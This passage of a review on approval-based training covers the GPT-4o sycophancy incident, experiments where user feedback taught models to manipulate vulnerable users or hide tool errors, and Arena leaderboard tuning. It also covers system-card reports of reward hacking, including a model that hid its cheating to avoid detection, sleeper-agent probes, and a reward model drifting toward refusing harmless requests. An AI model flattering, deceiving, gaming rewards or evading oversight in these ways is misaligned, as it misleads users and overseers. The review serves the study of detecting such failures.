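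The count has other limitations. Reversions per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, while pull requests overall rose by 1.8 and bug fixes by 2.6. He et al. had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones introduced by AI.

Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from 19% to 84%. He and colleagues reason that careless review would lead to more reversions and follow-up fixes, but this holds only for faults that show up soon after release.

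Open-source projects and AI developers show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person working with AI closed without explicit review. At He and colleagues' company, however, AI-written changes were as likely to get human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, so some of the gap elsewhere may come from who uses AI and what they use it for.

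Evidence on maintainability is mixed. Kadam cites a study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. Their development sped up only temporarily, but analyzer warnings and code complexity rose and stayed high. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment that found no maintainability penalty when developers extended code others had written with AI help. Both findings could be right, because more warnings don't necessarily make code harder to work with. In Kadam's own tests, having a model revise its code in response to an analyzer reduced warnings, but an AI judge rated the revised code lower for every model tested.

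## Reports from deployed systems

Most of the training experiments so far used small models. Companies tune far larger ones on feedback from millions of people, but they rarely explain publicly what went wrong. OpenAI published two such explanations in the spring of 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

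Users complained that the new version of OpenAI's model was obsequious, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI gave two somewhat different explanations for GPT‑4o's sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 29, says the main cause was that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" while trying to make the model's default personality more intuitive. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from May 2, describes several changes that may have caused it together.

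OpenAI builds an update by testing many small changes separately and then combining them in one model. Its reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update combined changes to the model's use of feedback, memory of earlier conversations and recent data. One of these changes added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

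Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Invented numbers show how changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower than a frank one on the primary signal, but 0.6 points higher on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a change moves a quarter of the total weight from the primary signal to the thumbs ratings, the flattering answer still scores 0.15 points lower overall. A second change of the same size would also look safe if tested alone. With both in place, the two signals have equal weight and the flattering answer scores 0.10 points higher. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights or said what the primary signal consists of.

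Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new model, and those users seemed to like it. But the A/B test was hardly an independent check, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If the added reward based on thumbs ratings had worked as intended, the results would have looked good whether or not the model had become sycophantic.

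The only warning came from experienced OpenAI staff who spend time talking to each new model, some of whom said this one felt slightly off. They had not been explicitly asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching emotional reliance, but its launch checks did not include a sycophancy test. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch.

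The company therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few testers' impressions. It relied on the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

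OpenAI's own measures did not show this regression, but people soon noticed it. Sycophancy may be easier to notice over a series of conversations than in a single answer, whereas a missing drug warning would not become more obvious with repetition. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to one compliment may be tired of them by the tenth. In its first post, OpenAI conceded that it had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

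OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would let some users try certain updates early and comment on them.
- It would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

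The April 29 post also promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in the feedback. That should help with bad advice whose results users eventually see, such as encouragement to quit a job on impulse. It would help much less with insecure code, because users can be satisfied with it for years.

### What OpenAI's accounts can establish

OpenAI's posts are good evidence of what the company did. It knows which tests it ran and who decided to launch, and it had little reason to claim falsely that it overruled its own testers.

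These reports are much weaker evidence about cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift toward sycophancy. The obvious test is to retrain the update without the thumbs reward and compare how sycophantic the two versions are. OpenAI's two posts include neither this comparison nor a measure of how much more sycophantic the model became. Outsiders can't run the test because they don't have the withdrawn model or the votes and reward weights used to train it. The incident fits the covariance account of sycophancy, but changes to memory or data could have caused part of the shift. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

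One incident also cannot show how common such failures are. Companies have the most reason to explain failures that users have already noticed. If an update had made ChatGPT's medical advice slightly less complete, perhaps nobody would have complained, and OpenAI might have had no reason to publish an explanation.

### Users and paid annotators

Users give the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, whereas much of the research on RLHF concerns paid annotators. An annotator usually judges an answer to someone else's question, follows written guidelines and has no personal stake in the result. A user may want a solution, but may also want reassurance or permission. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer.

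Users have one advantage over annotators, because they often find out whether an answer worked. Someone who has tried a suggested repair knows more about it than an annotator who has three minutes to judge it using a style guide. OpenAI says its thumbs signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. User feedback is also free and continuous, so developers have a strong incentive to use it.

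Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined where training on user feedback could lead. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback using KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from compared pairs. They repeated the cycle with fresh conversations until the reward stopped rising.

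They set up four kinds of conversation, and the model learned a different bad habit in each:

| Conversation | What earned a thumbs-up | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about an urge, such as taking drugs | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | No mention of an error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
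| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a loaded political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme, although the original model had behaved well in nearly all the conversations. The booking case resembles Lang and colleagues' software installer example, because the user can't see the error message in either one.

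In the first version of the therapy setting, every simulated user rewarded encouragement, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues ran it again with a mixture of users. When only 2% were willing to reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users and encourage them, while giving the others sensible advice. A developer might easily miss this, since someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with these vulnerable users. The trained models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

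Recognizing vulnerable users was probably easier here than it would be in practice. The researchers had another model write each user's background, with instructions to imply that vulnerable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Real people give less consistent clues, but a chatbot that remembers past conversations has far more clues to use.

Two attempts to prevent the behavior had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data barely changed how the model treated users but improved its scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though in some settings the trained model learned subtler manipulation instead.

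The experiments show that reinforcement learning can find and exploit users who reward bad behavior, even when they are rare. They don't show how common such users are, because the researchers set that number in advance. The researchers also didn't train a matching model on annotators' ratings, so the results don't measure how much worse user feedback is. Chandna and colleagues' doubts about the size of the effect concern paid annotators, so the two views could both be right. The GPT-4o update later gave the concern about users some real-world support, though most of what ChatGPT's users reported was much milder than what the simulated users received.

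### A model tuned for a public vote

Developers also compete for approval in public. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, the site whose votes Wen and colleagues used, choose between answers from two unnamed models. The organizers, who have published under the names LMSYS, LMArena and Arena, fit a version of the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes and rank the models by score. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

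When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, from Digital Watch, reported that this score put the model second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People could download only a different version. Arena's organizers said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). They also published more than 2,000 of that version's contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

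The organizers then tested the version Meta actually released, and it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AI News. Meta said it had optimized the experimental version for conversation and that it often tries different variants.

The episode is good evidence that a developer can tune a model to win many more votes, but weak evidence that the tuning made the model worse in ways voters couldn't see, because nobody published a comparison of the two versions' accuracy. The experimental model may have been just as accurate and only more talkative. Meta also didn't say how it had trained either version, so the difference in rank could have causes other than style.

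### Choosing the best of 27

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested at least 27 private variants on the Arena before the release of Llama 4. Some developers could test many versions this way and publish only the score of the one they released. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. They began the study after suspecting that the Arena was showing one of Cohere's models to voters too rarely.

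Publishing the best of several scores raises the result partly through luck, because scores based on a limited number of votes are noisy. To measure this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If those are 95% margins, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. That gap is harder to attribute to luck, although the margins still overlap slightly.

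In its reply, Arena disputed how much luck matters. It calculated that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, enough to turn an even contest into a 51.6% win rate, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but Arena objected, fairly, that these depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. Their paper also gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

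Arena also denied that its policy was secret or favored large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Willison was disappointed by an earlier, shorter response from the organizers because it didn't address the unpublished scores of the rejected variants.

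A developer who tests 27 variants may get a high score by luck, but may also find a variant that voters really prefer, an advantage that doesn't fade. The second possibility matters more for unseen properties. Arena regards it as a benefit and says that any substantial boost must come from real improvements to the model, but it measures improvement only by votes. Keeping the variant with the most votes is best-of-$N$ selection applied to whole models, with the same risk of making hidden faults more common.

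### Training on voters' questions

Developers can also get training data from the Arena. A company receives the prompts that voters send to its model. Of the prompts that Singh and colleagues saw in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To see how much such data helps, they fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different amounts of it. In the first test below, GPT-4o chooses between each copy's answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts and those of Llama 3.1 8B. The second test is a broad multiple-choice exam.

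| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on Arena prompts | Correct on the exam |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while exam scores stayed about the same. Singh and colleagues point to a decline on the exam, but it was small, and the copy trained on the most Arena data scored higher than the one trained on less. The result is better described as a large gain in approval with no gain in knowledge. Arena objects that no people voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show that a model's real Arena score would rise as much. The models also learned by imitating answers, not by being rewarded for votes, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about preference tuning.

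### Correcting the votes for style

The organizers had already been trying to separate style from substance before the Llama episode. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction for length and markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. It adds the difference in style to the usual formula:

$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})}=(s_A-s_B)+\gamma\,(x_A-x_B)$$

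Here $s$ is a model's strength, $x$ is a feature of its answer, such as length, and $\gamma$ is the influence of that feature on voters. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates all the strengths and $\gamma$ together. For example, suppose models A and B are equally strong, but A wins 60% of the votes only because its answers are longer. The correction removes the lead of about 70 points that A would otherwise have.

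Arena reported that after the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, after the organizers noticed that newer models were more expressive.

A formula like this can remove credit that an answer deserves. If one sumatriptan answer is longer because it includes the heart warning, correcting for length also removes some of the credit for the warning. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with tone, since positive answers may also tend to be better. The correction also covers only features that someone thought to count, so a model that wins votes by inventing plausible statistics would keep that advantage.

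It is hard to say how much style distorts individual votes. Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, and it describes one vote for an answer that made up details about *The Wizard of Oz*. The company sells annotation, so it has an interest in making public votes look bad. Without ties, two people choosing at random would disagree about half the time, so the figure implies that the votes Surge checked were no better than random choices by its own standard. That would be surprising for a typical sample.

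### Losses reported in 2026 system cards

Developers also report problems they found themselves, often in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts to earn reward) became 61% less frequent, but signs of it in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept discussing hacks about as often as before.

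*Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic compared the internals of the pretrained model with those of the finished one. Of the kinds of misbehavior Anthropic looked for, cheating on tasks had increased most. In one test, the model had a nearly perfect submission that it had obviously obtained by cheating. It reasoned about how to avoid detection and handed in a less suspicious one instead.

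The comparison covers everything that happened to the model after pretraining, so it doesn't show that training on approval caused the cheating. But Anthropic traced at least some of the effect to particular training data that reinforced such behavior. Usually only the developer can do this kind of tracing on a commercial model, and OpenAI's posts on GPT-4o contain nothing comparable.

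## Detecting a loss that ratings do not show

OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update gave reassuring results partly because it measured much the same thing as one of the training rewards. To find a loss that ratings do not show, a developer needs a measure that training has not pushed up and an earlier version of the model for comparison.

### An audit before and after tuning

The auditor randomly samples questions like those the model will face and has both the starting model and the tuned model answer them. Ordinary raters judge the answers under the usual time limit, without knowing which model wrote them. Experts or full test suites then determine whether each answer is correct. For each model, the auditor reports approval, correctness and the rater false positive rate side by side.

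Invented figures show why the audit needs all three. In every row below, raters accept 90% of right answers.

| | Approval | Correct | Wrong answers that raters accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75% | 70% | 40% |
| Tuned model, better answers | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Tuned model, more persuasive errors | 80% | 70% | 57% |
| Tuned model, silent regression | 80% | 65% | 61% |

A developer who tracked only approval would see the same five-point gain in all three tuned models.

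Wen and colleagues used this design, with 250 random questions for each task. They never showed a rater the same question twice, because someone who had already worked through it would be better at judging the second answer. The false positive rate should cover only questions that both models got wrong, as it did in their study.

An audit of the finished model can show a loss without showing which stage of training caused it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) therefore tests a version from every stage: pretrained, supervised, preference-tuned and reinforcement-tuned. It uses three families of open models and records the exact version of each. Outsiders can't make this comparison with commercial models because they can't get the pretrained version. Developers can also withdraw a commercial model during a study. When one did, the researchers ran both the old and new versions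 and reported the results separately.

### How many answers experts must check

Suppose 5% of the starting model's migraine answers omit a necessary warning, and the developer wants to know whether tuning has raised this to 7%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of answers to check from each model:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}=\frac{7.84\times 0.1126}{0.02^2}\approx 2{,}200$$

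Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two defect rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size.

That comes to 4,400 answers for the two models. If three physicians checked each one, they would provide 13,200 ratings, slightly more than went into the whole NOHARM benchmark. Detecting a smaller rise, from 5% to 6%, would take about 8,200 answers per model.

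A smaller audit can miss the problem. With 250 answers per model, the chance of detecting a rise in the defect rate from 5% to 7% is about 16%. The rate would have to rise to about 12% for the chance of detection to reach 80%. A small audit that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that nothing got worse.

The formula also assumes that the experts catch every defect. If they miss 30% of the defects in both models, they see rates of 3.5% and 4.9%, and the audit needs about 3,200 answers per model.

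Asking both models the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose both models omit the warning on 4% of questions, only the starting model omits it on another 1%, and only the tuned model omits it on another 3%. The rates are still 5% and 7%, but comparing the models question by question requires only about 780 questions. The size of the reduction depends on how often both models omit the warning on the same question, which the auditor won't know in advance.

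The result applies to only one tuned model, no matter how many answers the experts check. It takes several training runs to learn whether a training method tends to cause a loss, because results can vary with the random seed, as they did in Zhou's mathematics experiment.

### Rare and severe faults

Random samples are a poor way to detect changes in rare but serious faults. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a life-threatening omission and tuning doubles this to two in 1,000. Detecting the change would take about 23,500 checked answers per model. Finding no faults in 300 answers would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 1%.

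An auditor who knows where the fault occurs can sample only those questions and needs far fewer answers. Suppose the fault happens only when a user with heart disease asks about a migraine drug, such questions make up 1% of the total, and the fault rate on them rises from 10% to 20%. The auditor can detect that rise with about 200 answers per model, then multiply the rate on these questions by 1% to get the overall rate. SusVibes applies the same idea to code by using only tasks where a programmer had already introduced a vulnerability.

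The auditor has to guess correctly what to target. A sample of answers about heart patients won't reveal that the model has started to recommend wrong doses for children. A program or another model can partly solve this by flagging suspicious answers. Experts then review all the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest. The random sample shows roughly how many faults the flagging misses, but it is a poor way to find very rare ones.

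The setting of a question matters as well as its subject, since most standard benchmarks missed the errors of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models.

### Fixing one bias can strengthen another

When an audit finds that a reward model favors an irrelevant trait, such as padding, developers can subtract that trait's effect from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can push the model being trained toward a different fault. The traits that a reward model scores highly tend to be correlated, so if extra length no longer raises the reward, training may increase another trait that still does, such as a confident tone.

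Their analysis starts with a fixed collection of answers, the audit set, on which developers measure how strongly the learned reward $\tilde R$ depends on length. The repair subtracts that dependence:

$$M(\tilde R)=\tilde R-g\,\phi_1$$

Here $\phi_1$ is length and $g$ is its coefficient in a linear formula that predicts the reward from length and the other traits. On the audit set, the repaired reward has no remaining linear dependence on length by construction, so the developer learns nothing about what training will do by checking for that dependence there.

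To judge the repair, we have to compare a model tuned on $M(\tilde R)$ with one tuned on $\tilde R$. Let $\Delta J$ be the difference in their average true reward, and $\Delta_j$ the difference in some irrelevant trait.

| | No other irrelevant trait changes | Another irrelevant trait changes |
|---|---|---|
| True reward rises | Real fix | Fix with a side effect |
| True reward falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

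(Bias substitution also includes cases where another trait changes and true reward stays the same. If nothing changes, the repair has had no effect.)

### What a fixed audit set cannot show

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit set can always tell these four outcomes apart. Let $\mu_{\text{aud}}$ be the distribution of answers in the audit set, $R$ the true reward, $\Phi$ the list of traits and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. For any $\beta>0$, there are four starting models $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(1)},\dots,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(4)}$ for which two things hold:

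- The joint distribution of $\big(\tilde R,\,M(\tilde R),\,R,\,\Phi\big)$ under $\mu_{\text{aud}}$ is the same in all four cases, so any score $B$ that depends only on this distribution satisfies $B^{(1)}=B^{(2)}=B^{(3)}=B^{(4)}$.
- The tuned models, $\pi^{(k)}\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(k)}\,e^{M(\tilde R)/\beta}$, land in the four different cells of the table.

The result applies to ranking accuracy, win rates and the other usual benchmark scores, and even to a score that uses the true reward of every answer in the audit set.

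The proof is a worked example with three traits: length ($\phi_1$), stated confidence ($\phi_2$) and accuracy ($\phi_3$). Each follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The true reward is $\phi_3$, and the learned reward is $\phi_1+\phi_2+\phi_3$. The repair removes the length term, leaving $\phi_2+\phi_3$. The three traits are uncorrelated in the audit set, but in the starting model's own answers, length has correlation $\rho$ with confidence and $\sigma$ with accuracy.

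With bell curves, exact tuning shifts the average of each trait by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. Taking length out of the reward therefore changes average confidence by $-\rho/\beta$ and average accuracy by $-\sigma/\beta$. With $\beta=1$, four starting models give four outcomes:

| $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
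| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Real fix |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Fix with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The values of $\rho$ and $\sigma$ describe the starting model, and the audit set contains no information about them. (The published proof uses positive values of $\rho$, which make confidence fall. The definition counts a change in either direction, even a welcome one.)

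Several assumptions are technical. Rewards and traits must be bounded, so the proof cuts off the far tails of the starting models' bell curves. Each trait must be able to vary while the others stay fixed. Training must also reach the exact optimum.

The most important assumption in practice is that the audit set differs from the starting model's own outputs. If the audit set consists of those outputs and $\beta$ is known, an auditor can weight each answer by $e^{M(\tilde R)/\beta}$ to estimate what the tuned model will do. This estimate becomes unreliable when tuning favors answers the starting model rarely writes, because the sample will contain few of them. Standard reward benchmarks use fixed answers from other sources, so the theorem applies to them.

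Audit scores can still be useful despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy predicted how well the resulting models performed, with a rank correlation of 0.75 under best-of-$N$ selection and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. A developer could reasonably use such a score to discard bad reward models, but not to certify that a repair worked.

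By a companion theorem, an auditor who also measures the outputs of both tuned models can always identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because $\Delta J$ and $\Delta_j$ are averages over those outputs, but it is still a useful guide to what to measure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a short training run or best-of-$N$ selection with the repaired reward, ideally from two unrelated starting models, and checks on at least correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy.

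The guarantee covers only the traits on the auditor's list, and measuring $\Delta J$ still requires gold labels. A longer list also makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who tests ten independent traits at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one. Lamparth and colleagues accept that extra risk because they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real shift.

### Shorter answers, lower accuracy

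They then looked for bias substitution in a real training run. They tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, subtracting $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in the answer. They trained four copies for 600 steps at each of three values of $\lambda$.

| | Before this training | No penalty ($\lambda=0$) | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
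| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The strongest penalty shortened answers by 17% compared with training without a penalty, as intended. But accuracy on open questions fell by 15 percentage points while the models became more confident. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

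Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimization pressure shifting from length to confidence. Other work has found that reward models give hedged answers lower scores, and a length penalty adds to the incentive to drop hedges. The figures are stronger evidence for the loss of accuracy than for this explanation. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers didn't test whether their reward model favored confidence among answers of the same length, or whether the penalized models refused more questions.

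The size of the loss is also uncertain. The 95% interval for trivia accuracy under the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%, and the changes under the milder penalty are borderline statistically significant. The experiment used one model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

In the runs without a penalty, trivia accuracy stayed at 56%, and neither confidence nor calibration got worse. Training against a learned reward therefore doesn't always erode these properties, even when the reward model has flaws to exploit. Lamparth and colleagues cite a separate audit in which this reward model rewarded 10 of 17 suspect features that a stronger model disfavored, including an invented quotation attributed to a named official.

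But 600 steps is a short run, and it trained only a small set of added weights. The developer had already instruction-tuned the model, so some damage may have occurred before the run, and the model's calibration error was high from the start.

Shorter answers might also be more sycophantic. The researchers analyzed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favor endorsement, although in the training experiment the researchers found no clear change in how often models abandoned an answer when the user objected.

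### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published methods for removing length bias, using five reward models. One fits a curve relating reward to length across all answers and subtracts it from the rewards. On a set of general instructions, this method cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04.

That figure pools answers to different questions, but best-of-$N$ selection compares only answers to the same question. Within each question, the average size of the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.12 rather than 0.10, and its direction reversed for three of the reward models, which scored shorter answers higher.

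The researchers then had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers, before and after the repair. An AI judge that adjusted for length preferred the choices made after the repair for two reward models and those made before it for two others, all by small margins. On school mathematics, one reward model's choices fell from 71.5% correct to 67.9%. The other method, which removes a length-related direction from the reward model's internal activations, improved results on general instructions for four of the five reward models.

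They also reviewed 30 published works on repairing reward biases and found none with enough evidence to certify a real fix:

- Five showed true reward falling in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from the retest above, and one of the two is an earlier method by some of the same researchers.
- Twelve reported better results from the tuned model but did not measure enough other traits to rule out a shift.
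- Thirteen did not isolate or measure the repair's effect on the tuned model.

None of them measured the tuned model's stated confidence. The evidence is therefore incomplete, but the survey does not show that the repairs failed. Some of the twelve may well work, and a repair with a side effect can still be worth using. But a developer who adopts one should audit the resulting model instead of relying on the published scores.

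### Searching inside the model

Gold labels are expensive, and a tool that recognized bad answers from a model's internal activity would save much of the work of collecting them. Researchers at Anthropic built one such tool, a probe, and tested it on "sleeper agents", models trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. To build the probe, they had a model process the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and took the difference between the two sets of internal activations. This difference defines a direction, and the probe scores later outputs by how far their activations lie along it.

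On the sleeper agents, the probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, which is how often it gives a randomly chosen flawed output a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing would score 50%.

Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on the programming model they had trained, whose faults nobody had introduced deliberately. The probe did little better than guessing, even after they replaced the fixed direction with a small neural network and searched over many settings.

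This is probably because a sleeper agent has to recognize its trigger and switch behavior, which leaves a clear internal signal. A model that writes a wrong program because it cannot solve the problem may have no internal signal that distinguishes the program from a correct one. The setup of that experiment is disputed, but the result is still a good reason to test detectors on faults that arose during ordinary training, since a high score on planted faults is weak evidence that a detector will find ordinary ones.

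### Tracing a fault to the training data

Data attribution traces a behavior back to the training examples that may have caused it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment on models that learn from insecure code and then misbehave in unrelated conversations. The researchers took a mixed set of secure and insecure code and removed the half closest to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's internal features for toxic content. This reduced the number of misaligned outputs from 87 to 57, which was better than removing examples at random and about as good as having a language model choose which to remove. The published description doesn't give the total number of outputs, so we can't convert these counts into rates.

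Attribution can also explain a loss that a repair has caused. Lamparth and colleagues discuss a 2026 experiment by George Wang, Elizabeth Donoway and Daniel Murfet, who estimated how each preference pair affected a reward model's benchmark scores, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. Accuracy on one group of easy safety comparisons fell by 44 percentage points. The researchers traced the fall to pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. The reweighting had reduced the influence of those pairs, so the reward model became more favorable to refusing harmless requests.

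This kind of tracing starts from a fault that someone has already noticed.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Model diffing looks for differences between two models without requiring a list of faults to check for. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers have used it to study the effects of fine-tuning and distillation and how concepts develop during pretraining. One method, the crosscoder, learns a single dictionary of internal features from the activations of both models. If a feature has a large weight in one model and a small weight in the other, tuning may have added or removed it.

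*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that Anthropic used model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how behavior related to recognizing evaluations emerged during training. It also extends the method to models with different architectures, so a developer could compare a new model with an older one of another design. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that some apparent differences come from how the dictionary learns, not from the models.

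Auditors may not need access to a model's internals to detect how tuning changed it. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a method based on internal features with one in which a language model describes the behavioral differences between two models. The two performed about equally well, and the language model's descriptions were usually more abstract. Either method might reveal that a tuned model has started to quote more statistics, but someone still has to look up whether those statistics are true.

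## Oversight that lets the rater see more

An audit finds a loss after training has caused it, but developers can also try to prevent the loss by informing raters better before they vote. Lang and colleagues' correction works around a rater's mistaken belief, whereas this approach tries to change it. Researchers have tested four designs: written critiques, debates between models, votes cast after raters see the consequences, and answers written to be easy to check.

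### Written critiques

A critic is a model that reads a question and an answer and lists the answer's faults for the rater. OpenAI built an early one, CriticGPT, to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the procedure:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries.
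2. The critic wrote several critiques of the altered code, and the contractors ranked them.
3. RLHF trained the critic on these rankings.
4. For each new answer, a search compared 28 possible critiques and kept the one with the highest reward, plus an adjustable bonus for each passage it criticized.

Contractors could check the critiques against the inserted bug. They agreed with each other less when ranking critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those rankings did much worse.

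In one example, a user asked ChatGPT for a function that opens only files inside the folder `/safedir`. The code checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`. The critic flagged that files in a similarly named folder, such as `/safedir2`, would also pass. Someone who tried the function on a few ordinary files would not notice this.

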